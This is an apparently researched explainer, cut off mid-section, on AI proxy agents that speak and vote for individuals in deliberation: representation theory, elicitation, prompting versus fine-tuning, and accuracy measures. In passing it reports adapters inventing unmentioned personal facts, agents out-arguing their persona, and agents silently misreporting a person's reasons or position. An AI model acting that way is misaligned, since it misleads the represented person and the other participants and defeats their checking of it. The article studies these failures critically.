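# AI agents that speak for individuals in deliberation: accurate likeness or idealised deliberator

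## What does it mean for an AI agent to deliberate on a person's behalf?

A proxy agent is an AI agent that takes part in a discussion or decision in place of a particular person, called the represented person. In current systems, the agent is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works from material about that person, such as an interview, survey answers or a record of earlier choices. It reads what the other participants have written and replies in the person's name, and it may then rank proposals or vote.

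An AI agent that deliberates on a person's behalf can misjudge what the person thinks. It can also report the person's opinion accurately when the opinion rests on a mistake, and then somebody has to decide whether the agent should repeat that opinion.

### Deliberation and the shortage of attention

Deliberation is collective decision-making in which participants exchange reasons and may change their minds. Political theorists sometimes require less. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) require only that people communicate with one another and weigh their preferences, values and interests on a matter of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction in terms. They contrast deliberation with aggregation, the counting of votes, though established democracies normally do both. People talk, agree where they can,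 and vote on what is left.

On this account, discussion has a purpose of its own. It should help people understand the issue, what others want from it, and their own interests, which they may not have worked out beforehand. This makes a proxy agent's task harder than that of a postal ballot, which only conveys a settled choice. A person who takes part in a discussion may leave with a different opinion, so an agent in that person's place needs some way of responding to good arguments.

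The best-known attempt at serious public deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which a sample of the public discusses one contentious question and makes a recommendation. Few people get to take part. Low and Duys point out in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that assemblies are slow and expensive to convene and have room for a few dozen people at a time.

Letting everyone vote online has not solved the problem either. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, gives two examples in *Augmented Democracy*. Decide Madrid let residents direct public investment, including €30 million in one round, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual put Senate bills to the public for over a decade and collected a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo concluded that people lacked time and "cognitive bandwidth", and that better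 communication technology would not help those who already had more to read than they could manage. In his talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he notes that in the 114th US Congress the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. That is nearly ninety bills a week over the two-year Congress.

This diagnosis is debatable, because people also skip votes when they doubt that anyone will act on the result, and a proxy can't remove that doubt. Still, most people in Madrid did not take part even though €30 million was at stake.

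### From augmented democracy to working agents

The idea of a software proxy predates the technology. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) trace it to proposals from 2005 and 2007 called "e-democracy" and "deliberationware". The best-known version is Hidalgo's, which he suggested to some friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago on 11 January 2018 and presented in a TED talk the same year.

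In what Hidalgo called augmented democracy, each citizen would have a digital twin, a model that uses data about a person to predict what that person would say or do. The citizen would supply the data, from questionnaires to reading habits and purchases, and would pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. The twin would then predict the citizen's vote on each bill before the legislature. A citizen who liked the results could let the twin decide on its own, and a more cautious one could have it ask before every decision. Hidalgo did not oversell these systems, and he wanted the first ones to be unofficial and non-binding.

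Hidalgo's twins were mainly meant to predict votes. He hoped a "congress of avatars" would give people something to argue about, but the avatars did not need to argue themselves. Language models made it possible for avatars to argue, because these models can answer objections as well as write in someone's name.

The first step was still prediction, for which Gudiño-Rosero, working with Hidalgo, trained language models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between campaign proposals (*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes models trained to stand in for individual members of small groups seeking consensus. Low, Duys and colleagues opened Habermolt, a public platform where agents join discussions while their users are away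 (*HABERMOLT*, 2026).

In the newest of these systems, from November 2026, Anthis and colleagues had an agent interview each of 746 participants and then speak for that participant in a discussion among agents about how to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. Others want agents to cast actual votes. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from users' past actions and vote for them in online organisations, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore agrees with him that turnout is a problem but would rather give people a secret ballot to cast themselves.

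### Mediation, simulation and representation

Proxy agents share a literature, and often a codebase, with two other uses of AI from which they differ in purpose.

Mediation helps people who are present. The standard example is the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that takes the written opinions of a group and drafts a statement the members might all accept. They criticise the draft and the system revises it. Anthis and colleagues note that participants often prefer its statements to those of human mediators. The system chooses between drafts by predicting how each member would rank them, but the members then read the chosen draft and can object. The method is limited because the people remain the participants. A mediator can process thousands of contributions, but somebody has to write each one and come back when the discussion moves on.

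Simulation is used to find something out. It doesn't require the people simulated to be present, and usually no decision depends on it directly. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that the company Simile builds digital twins that businesses survey in place of real customers, and that investors have valued it at $2 billion. If one twin misrepresents its customer, the client gets a slightly worse forecast, but the customer loses no say in anything. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out across a large sample. A simulation can therefore be useful about a population but unreliable about most of the people in it. Jarrett and colleagues observe that models given only a demographic description tend to fit this pattern, being passable on a group's sentiment but weaker on anything finer.

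When an agent represents someone, an error misuses that particular person's say in the decision. Jarrett and colleagues define representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in a collective decision through a proxy. Their wording follows the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who in 1967 defined representing as to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* begins from the same definition. In Pitkin's account, representation involves more than resemblance, because the represented person also authorises the representative to act and can later hold them to account. By that standard, a retailer that built a perfect digital twin of a customer from her receipts without asking her could predict her vote on anything but would not represent her.

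Low and colleagues include something like this in what they call AI-delegated deliberation. The person supplies the input, the agent acts in the person's absence, and the person can inspect and correct what the agent said. Low and Duys add that every earlier scheme for digital twins, augmented democracy included, gave people no further say once the twin existed. That overlooks part of Hidalgo's proposal, which let users correct a twin's wrong predictions, change its algorithm and withdraw their data, although in 2018 he had no working twin for anyone to correct.

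The same software can simulate deliberation or deliberate on a real person's behalf, which explains much of the confusion between the two. Before Anthis and colleagues recruited human participants for their agents, they ran 5,947 discussions in which the agents spoke for invented personas. These agents interviewed, argued and settled on budgets much as the later ones did, but the discussions were simulations because there was no real person whose views the agents could get wrong.

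### Fine-tuning and conditioning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces after a given input. Developers have two basic ways to make a general model speak for a particular person.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters. Jarrett and colleagues used opinions and critiques people typed during real consensus-finding sessions, and Gudiño-Rosero used choices between pairs of policies. After enough examples, the model's output shifts towards what those people wrote or chose.

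Conditioning puts text about the person into the model's input, ahead of the question, without changing the model's parameters. The text might be an interview transcript or a page of notes. On Habermolt, it is a document that the agent keeps about its user and consults whenever it joins a discussion. One model can serve any number of people because only the text differs.

The choice between notes and fine-tuning affects what the represented person can check. They can read a page of notes and strike out a wrong line, but they can't open a fine-tuned model and find where it stores their opinion on bus lanes. With either method, the model also has a default position on an issue, which it takes when it represents no one, and that default can fill the gaps where the notes or examples run out.

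### Delegates, trustees and the case of Ana

Political theory has long distinguished between a delegate, who should express the views of the person they represent, and a trustee, who should use their own judgement about what serves that person. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee view in his 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

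Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, applied the distinction between delegates and trustees to language models. Their delegate predicts how a given voter would vote. Their trustee estimates how much a yes and a no would each benefit that voter in the near term and the long term, weights the estimates, and votes for the option with the higher total.

The terms "delegate" and "trustee" need some care when applied to AI agents. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that the distinction conflates three questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to the threat of sanctions. Burke's answer to the first was the nation's. He told the voters of Bristol that once they had elected him, he was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. A personal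 agent that put the nation's good first would be of little use to its owner. When researchers call a proxy agent a trustee, they mean that it uses its own judgement to serve one person, which is only part of what Burke meant.

A second pair of terms describes which version of the person the agent represents. Fidelity is how closely a proxy agent's answers, reasons and conduct match those of the person as they are. Idealisation replaces the person's present views with those they would hold under better conditions, such as more information or more time to reflect. An influential version is "extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in 2004. Fulay and colleagues explain it as the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had longer to deliberate. They treat the contrast between present and idealised views as closely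 matching the one between delegate and trustee.

The match is close but imperfect, because a trustee asks what would be good for the person, whereas an idealising agent asks what the person would think. Someone who understood a tax perfectly might still support it out of concern for her neighbours, even though it would cost her money. An agent working from her idealised views would vote for the tax, while a trustee guarding her interests might vote against it.

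Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers €5 a day to enter the centre, and a residents' meeting will discuss the plan tonight. Ana drives to work and cannot attend, so her proxy agent will go instead. She has told it that she opposes the charge because it will cost her €10 a day and because the first bus leaves too late for her shift. She is right about the bus but wrong about the price, and the agent can see the correct figure in the text of the proposal.

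The agent could argue against the charge, as a delegate would, because that is Ana's position. But it still has to decide what to say about the money. If it tells the meeting that the charge is €10, it reports Ana's belief accurately but gets the charge wrong, and anyone with a copy of the proposal can correct it. If it mentions only the bus, it keeps her conclusion but drops one of her two reasons without telling her.

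The agent could argue for the charge on the ground that Ana would support it if she knew the price. Anyone can check the price in the proposal, but Ana's change of mind is a prediction and therefore less certain. Over a five-day week she would pay €25 instead of the €50 she expected, which may still be more than she is willing to spend, and the bus still leaves too late. A trustee could also argue for the charge, but on the ground that cleaner air would do Ana good whatever she thinks of the price.

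Or the agent could message Ana before the meeting to tell her that the charge is €5 and ask whether she still opposes it. Her answer would reflect her current view with the error corrected, so her actual and better-informed opinions on this point would be the same. Answering would take her only a minute, but an agent that asked her about every bill in Congress would leave her with much of the work it was supposed to take off her. And if Ana is on shift and doesn't see the message before the meeting starts, her agent will have to argue one side or say nothing.

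## How is an agent built from a person's words and choices?

Ana's agent could bring up the late bus only because Ana had mentioned it. If she had just ticked "oppose" on a form, the agent would have had her conclusion without her reasons, and could have done little at the meeting except repeat that she opposed the charge. So the first step in building an agent is elicitation, drawing out a person's views through interviews, surveys, choices or existing records. The second is getting a language model to use what the person supplied.

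### Interviews, surveys and old posts

The slowest method is to interview the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI voice interviewer that spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It covered a fixed list of topics, from life stories to current issues, and made up its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Interviews suit a proxy agent because people can raise things that nobody thought to ask about, such as a work shift that starts before the first bus. But two hours on childhood, work and politics may not cover road pricing, and an interview records only what people report about themselves. When the same participants played economic games for real money, neither their interviews nor their survey answers helped the models predict what they would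 do.

Surveys lose those surprises, but they make people's answers easier to compare. Everyone answers the same questions in the same format, so a developer can learn from thousands of other people which answers tend to go together. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which has more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. But a ticked box doesn't record the reason for the answer. Ana and a neighbour who hates number-plate cameras would both tick "oppose", for different reasons. Long questionnaires also tire people, and Xu, Adams and colleagues note in *VISTA* (2026) that tired people answer with less care.

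Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys were about equally useful for capturing a person's general social attitudes, and that using both was better than using either alone. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no better than a list of demographic details, so services that build agents from a short bio may gain little over using demographics.

A person's letters, notes and posts already exist, so using them takes no extra time from that person, and nobody wrote them to please a researcher. But they cover only what the person happened to write about. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than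 without them, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Newer models may infer more from the same text, but they would still have to guess at any opinion the person never wrote down.

### Stating preferences and showing them

Most of this material is what people say about themselves. Economists call this stated preference and contrast it with revealed preference, which they infer from what a person chooses. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which is the better guide for an AI agent choosing on a person's behalf.

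The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed 267 of them, after removing six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text into theirs. Each participant first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum or a chance of a larger one. Some pairs had an obviously better option, some were hard to choose between, and some were of a kind that often leads people to choose inconsistently. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, while they could still see their earlier choices. They also decided whether an agent should get their instructions or their choices. Finally, they made 13 similar new choices themselves.

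For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents on Claude Opus 4.5, one given the participant's written instructions and the other given the participant's choices. They then counted how many of the participant's new choices each agent predicted correctly. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonus could depend on an agent's decisions.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted |
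|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 of the person's choices | 74% |

The language model scored higher with the choices than with the instructions, but only by three percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs or the pairs prone to inconsistent answers. When Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the same 13 choices, it scored 75%, so the language model extracted no information from them that a much simpler method could not.

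The instructions people wrote for their agents did worse than their choices, seemingly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's choices, they worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the human ones, so some of the gap between the two may just reflect the effort put into writing them. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than the human ones.

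The gap was widest among people whose choices were inconsistent by the usual economic standard. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble, but switch to the gamble when the chances of winning each are reduced by the same proportion. For people who never did this, instructions and choices worked about equally well.

Participants were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. The agent given their choices predicted more accurately for 46% of them, the agent given their instructions did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 44% of participants handed their decisions to the less accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

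A service therefore can't rely on its users to know how best to instruct an agent. It could instead hold back a few of each user's decisions and check which agent predicts them best. Giving one agent both the user's written instructions and their past choices doesn't solve the problem either, because the two conflicted on about a quarter of the questions. In those cases Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%, so Ana could give two services the same material and get different votes.

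Choosing between lotteries also differs from taking part in a residents' meeting, because people don't have to explain which gamble they chose but do have to explain their views in a discussion. A list of choices contains no explanations. If Ana had voted against three earlier road charges, an agent could predict a fourth "no" with some confidence, but those votes would contain nothing about the bus. Choices look most useful for predicting her final vote, but the agent needs her words for the discussion before it.

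### Choosing the next question

Few people will sit through 500 questions, and many of the answers would be predictable from the others. Adaptive interviewing picks each question based on the answers so far and how much the next answer is likely to reveal.

Suppose Ana's agent estimates a 50% chance that she would support the €5 charge. It could ask whether she prefers tea or coffee, or whether she would take the bus if an earlier one ran. Suppose also that drivers split evenly on both questions. Tea drinkers and coffee drinkers support the charge equally often, so her answer would leave the estimate at 50%. But 80% of drivers who would take an earlier bus support the charge, compared with 20% of those who wouldn't. In information theory, a 50% chance counts as one bit of uncertainty, and an 80% or 20% chance as about 0.72 bits. Asking about the bus would therefore remove about 0.28 bits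 of uncertainty, while asking about tea would remove none.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes this rule, information gain, from two simpler ones. An agent can ask its questions in a fixed order, whatever the person says. It can also ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict, but it would then rate the tea question as highly as the bus question.

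Calculating information gain requires knowing how people's answers to different questions are related. Xu and colleagues learned this from American and British answers to the World Values Survey. Their system summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers and measures the uncertainty in each. After every answer, it estimates how much each remaining question would help to predict the others and asks the most helpful one. It stops when even the best question would help only a small fraction as much as the first. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and achieved 94% of the improvement that the person's full set of answers would have brought, while standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42%. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang and Zollo (2025) use a language model to simulate the answers a person might give later and identify what is still uncertain.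 This also worked better than the alternatives they tried in tests on opinion polling.

In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes training a model to be a good interviewer. The training starts with a large collection of questionnaires in which every answer carries an anonymous label for the person who gave it. A model learns to guess the label from the answers. For each person, a program then searches for the order of questions that most quickly makes the right label probable, and the model trains on those sequences as examples of efficient interviews. The model would still be limited to the questions in the original questionnaires, so Branwen suggests simulating thousands of people who can answer any question. But the model would generate their answers, so an interviewer trained on them could inherit the model's blind spots.

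All the methods above use other people, real or simulated, to learn what to ask, so they should work best for someone who resembles those people. An adaptive survey would include a question about Ana's bus only if buses had mattered to enough earlier respondents. Asking "Is there anything else?" at the end would take a minute and might prompt her to mention it.

### Putting the person in the prompt

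The easiest way to turn this material into an agent is conditioning, also called prompting. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) prints the instruction given to its digital twins, which begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human". The participant's profile follows, with summaries first and then the raw answers.

Many systems called "personal agents" or "digital twins" work this way, without personal fine-tuning. Examples include Park and colleagues' main simulations, both of Ellis and Huang's agents, and the agents on Habermolt, which use notes on each user. Such agents may seem to their users to have learned who they are, but each is a general model supplied with a file about the user.

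If the file is long, the system can keep it outside the model's input and fetch only the passages that are relevant to the current question, which engineers call retrieval. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) built agents for public figures from their past interviews. Giving the model 100 exchanges relevant to the question produced answers closer to what the person had said than giving it 100 random ones.

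A profile can also be numeric. Xu and colleagues feed their 32 numbers to a second network, which converts them into an adjustment to the language model's internal calculations. On a small Llama model, this worked as well as or better than putting the same survey answers in the prompt, and the prompt no longer grew with every answer. But as with a fine-tuned model, Ana couldn't check this kind of profile for mistakes by reading it.

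### Training on a person's words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning on a person's text raises the probability of the tokens that the person really wrote. Formally, it minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(wₜ | everything before wₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the likelihood objective.

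Suppose Ana once wrote "the first bus leaves too late", and the model, given the words up to "too", assigns "late" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training shifts each adjustable parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The process repeats across everything Ana has written, usually several times. When the text is a conversation, developers generally calculate the loss only on Ana's messages and use everyone else's as context.

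Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a model separately on the work of each of 50 writers. This raised the log-probability of text the model had not seen by 0.473 per token, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.6, for example from 0.20 to 0.32. Retrieving passages by the same writers raised the log-probability by only 0.060, which increases the probability by about 6%. The result depended on the model, and the gain from training almost vanished on a version of Llama.

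Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. If W is one of these, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + s × B × A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Take a matrix of three rows and three columns, and set s to 1. Let B be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.1, 0.2, 0). Multiplying the whole row by each number in the column gives the changes to W:

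| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Six numbers determine nine changes, but the changes can't be arbitrary because every row has to be a multiple of the same row.

At full size the saving is much greater. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A eight rows high, they contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Adapting 64 such matrices would take about 4.19 million numbers, which is the size of the private adapters that Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*

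### One adapter for everyone or one each

An adapter can be trained for one person or shared across a population. Park and colleagues trained shared adapters and tested them on participants whose answers were not used in training. The adapters had learned how people's accounts of themselves relate to their answers, but everything the system knew about each new participant came from the interview and survey in the prompt. The adapters raised the accuracy of the same open model from 69.0% to 75.2%. When the researchers trained and prompted the model with demographic details alone, it reached only 62.2%.

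*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* reports that Kolluri and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, fine-tuning on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in social-science experiments. Shared training can have side effects. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 became worse at following instructions after it was fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers.

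With private adapters, a separate set of numbers is trained on each person's text. Alternatively, a second network, trained on many users, can produce an adapter directly from a new user's examples, without a new training run for each person. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares this method with the other arrangements.

Much of a private adapter is the same from one user to the next. Sui and colleagues found that 32 patterns of change, learned from one group of users, accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other people's adapters (measured by squared size), while random patterns accounted for less than 1%. Their own system shares almost everything between users and fits just eight numbers to each one. It beat private adapters on all six tasks they tried, which involved classification, predicting ratings and generating text.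 Eight numbers may work less well for representing Ana's opinion of road pricing.

### Does personal training beat a good prompt?

Training a model on a person's own messages probably makes it sound more like them than giving it a written profile does. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a private adapter for each of five people on their side of role-play chats, using about 1,000 messages from each person across training and testing. A judge then saw the person's real next message beside an artificial one and had to pick the human one. The adapters' messages passed as human 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Messages from a model prompted with a written profile of the person passed only 24% of the time, but this was a different model from the one used with the adapters, which may explain part of the gap.

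Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 100 public figures and compared it with the same small model given 100 of the figure's interview answers in its input. The adapters matched the figures' personalities slightly better, but they contradicted known facts about them in 16.6% of answers, against 13.8% for the prompted model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what they know. However, the adapters also did better on multiple-choice questions about the figures, which complicates that conclusion. A single adapter for all 1,000 figures in the full collection did worst, with contradictions in 18.2% of answers. It was given little more than a name, whereas Park and colleagues' shared adapter was given each person's own account.

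Deng's test of missing facts is more worrying for a proxy agent. It used 50 invented users with recorded conversations, and some questions were about things the users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. A system that retrieved passages from the conversations correctly recognised that the information was missing 99.0% of the time. The private adapters did so 8.7% of the time, and mostly made up a plausible answer instead. Even when given the retrieval system's instruction to admit ignorance, they reached only 53.3%. If someone at the residents' meeting asked whether Ana drives because she has a disabled parent to look after, an agent built with such an adapter might well say yes, even if she had never mentioned one.

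The obvious remedy is to use both an adapter for the person's manner and stored text for facts about them. Deng found that a small classifier, given only the wording of a question, could choose fairly well between the two.

### The "Guardian Angels" design

*Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026) gives the fullest plan for a personal model, which would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences. One proposed use is in politics, where the model would take part in far more decisions than its user has time for and refer back only those it was unsure about. Branwen has founded a company to build such models, but so far the design is a proposal with a prototype in progress.

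Branwen doesn't think prompting can make a chatbot imitate a particular person. Training gives chatbots a strong personality of their own, and by Branwen's account, pasting 100,000 tokens of someone's writing into one doesn't make it write like them. The chatbot also loses any corrections when a session ends, unless somebody adds them to an ever longer prompt.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) offers some support for the complaint about style. Two open models wrote blog posts imitating real bloggers, with samples of the blogger's writing or a description of their style in the prompt. On a measure of authorship similarity, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and sets by different bloggers scored 0.626. The main model, which imitated 50 bloggers, scored 0.508 with the best prompting method, so its imitations were less like the blogger's posts than another blogger's posts were.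 Both models were mid-sized, and stronger ones might do better.

Branwen's alternative begins with an open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, ideally one that doesn't already have a fixed chatbot personality. The first subject is Branwen, who has about a gigabyte of training text, including more than a million chat messages, millions of words from a personal website, and posts from several forums. Branwen could later add emails, flashcards and personality tests.

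The model would first train on the raw text. It would then write a profile of its user and notes on what each document shows about them, and train again on the annotated version. The second round is included because models often fail to recall a fact that appears in only one wording in their training data. Throughout, the developers would measure the model's loss on held-out writing, such as recent comments, and keep the changes that reduced it.

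Most fine-tuning stops at this point, but Branwen's model would keep learning through a technique called dynamic evaluation. Whenever its user wrote something or corrected it, the model would train on the new text so that it didn't repeat the mistake. Each update would include a small share of older, general text to keep the model from forgetting its general skills. Branwen estimates that this would cost more than three times as much as running an ordinary model. LoRA would be enough at first, but Branwen expects it to fall behind full fine-tuning once a user's data reaches billions of tokens.

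The model would also ask the user questions. Branwen doubts that recording everything a person does would reveal much about their deeper preferences, because daily life is repetitive and seldom calls for an opinion on anything strange. To choose a question, several versions of the model would each predict the user's answer, and a question on which their predictions differed would be a good one to ask. A new version would eventually replace the one that predicted worst. Every exchange would go into a log that nobody can overwrite, and the developers could use it to rebuild the agent when a better base model came out.

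The log and the questions seem the soundest parts of the plan, since they would be just as useful to an agent that relied on prompting. Continual updating is riskier. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 got worse at following instructions, and Deng's adapters had similar trouble on real product ratings, although Branwen considers forgetting largely solved. Continual updating also means that the agent speaking for Ana tonight is not quite the one she checked last week. Hardly anyone has a gigabyte of their own writing. Branwen hopes that the method, once it works, can be made to work with little or no text, but nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

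Branwen would count it as one sign of success if a one-sentence topic produced an essay fit to publish under Branwen's own name without heavy revision. The blogger Lydia Nottingham has tried something simpler, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on her posts. She read some samples, liked them, and recognised in them a "ghost, whisper, shadow of myself". She still plans to test whether the model can predict her opinion of things she hasn't yet encountered.

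### Style is not judgement

For a proxy agent, the item on Nottingham's list matters more than the resemblance. Tests of imitation often deliberately leave out judgement. In both Sawant's test and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the model receives a summary of what the author said and has to restate it in the author's style. An agent could pass such a test perfectly and still be unable to predict what the author would say about anything new. Conversely, Ellis and Huang's better agent predicted people's decisions without access to anything they had written.

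The likelihood objective helps to explain why a model can match a person's style without matching her views. Suppose Ana writes, "I'm against the charge because the first bus leaves too late for my shift." Only one of those 14 words states her position. If a model gave "against" and "for" a probability of 0.5 each, its loss on that word would be 0.69 higher than that of a model certain of "against". Averaged over the sentence, the difference is 0.05 per word, about a tenth of the per-token improvement Deng's adapters got from learning each writer's style. A model can therefore cut its loss considerably by learning Ana's phrasing while learning almost nothing about her politics.

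Branwen answers that a model has to understand someone's values to predict their words very well. That is plausible given enough text, since a model that always predicted the next word correctly would also have to predict Ana's verdict. But her phrasing appears in everything she writes, while her views on road pricing might appear only twice. With the amount of text most people have, a model will learn the phrasing long before the views.

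Developers who want an agent to reproduce the person's judgement can hide a decision the person has already made and train or test the model on that decision alone. Otherwise the agent's resemblance to the person may mislead the people meant to check it. If Ana's agent wrote in favour of the charge, with her usual abbreviations and joke about the buses, her neighbours would have no reason to doubt that she had changed her mind.

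## What would count as an accurate representation, and how can it be measured?

One test is to hide one of Ana's decisions from her agent and see whether the agent can predict which side she took. But an agent that passes can still represent her badly at a residents' meeting, where people also give reasons and make deals.

### Five things an agent could match

Suppose Ana now knows that the charge is €5 and still opposes it, but only mildly. She would accept it if an earlier bus ran. An agent that tells the meeting she opposes the charge has matched her answer. If it adds that she would oppose any charge, it has got the strength of her opinion wrong, and it will turn down an earlier bus that she would have accepted. If it tells the meeting that she dislikes the number-plate cameras, it has got her reason wrong. The meeting might then drop the cameras and believe it had dealt with her objection.

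An agent can get all of that right and still behave unlike her. Ana might make her point once and concede that the air in the centre is bad, while her agent posts a hundred words in every round and concedes nothing. This affects the result. In their simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that, with no change in what the personas wanted, agents had more influence when their personas included instructions to write more or cooperate less, when they spoke later, and when they were built on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models.

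The last thing to match is the person's effect on the outcome. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by comparing the budget a persona wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |persona's share − group's share|

Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 between four priorities and the group settles on 25 each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. It would also be 80 if the agent had said nothing and the group had split the money evenly by default. A score of 100 would mean the persona got everything it asked for, which few people manage in a real meeting. An agent that argued more ruthlessly than Ana could score higher than she would have herself. Influence is worth measuring, but a faithful agent would have as much influence as Ana would have had, even if that was very little.

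An agent can also misreport a person's position and still have the same effect on the decision as that person would have had. If Ana's agent said she supported the charge as long as the city first added an earlier bus, the meeting might adopt the same compromise she would have won by opposing the charge. She would get the result she wanted, but the minutes would wrongly list her as a supporter.

### Agreement on held-out questions

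Researchers mostly measure answers, because answers are easy to score. They keep some of the person's answers from the agent, ask it those questions, and count the matches:

agreement = questions on which agent and person give the same answer ÷ questions asked

The held-out questions have to be new to the agent in substance as well as in wording. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of their interview questions with items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey items because an interview question was too similar. Even then, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining items and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. This is legitimate because an agent is supposed to draw inferences from what its person has told it, but the score will be lower on topics the interview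 didn't cover.

Famous experiments cause a related problem, because their results may be in the model's training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether digital twins tend to stick with a preselected option, as people do. The twins did so in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one.

When answers lie on a scale, researchers usually give partial credit for near misses. Both Peng and colleagues and *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset of that name, use

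accuracy = 1 − |agent's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, an agent that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. This formula is generous, because an agent that answered 4 for everybody would score 0.71 if people's answers were spread evenly over the seven points. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers scored 0.629.

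Neither formula accounts for how sure the agent was. Park and colleagues therefore also asked for a probability for each answer and computed Brier scores. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An agent that is 90% sure Ana opposes the charge scores 0.01 if she does and 0.81 if she doesn't, while one that is 60% sure scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower is better, so overconfidence worsens the score. This measure is useful for a proxy agent because an agent that can recognise when it is guessing can ask the person it represents before it votes.

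### Correlation, and which way to calculate it

Agreement doesn't show whether an agent can tell people apart. Correlation across people does. For a single question, it compares the agents' answers a with the people's answers h over everyone in the sample:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(h − mean h) ÷ √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(h − mean h)²]

It is 1 when the agents' answers rise exactly in step with the people's, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

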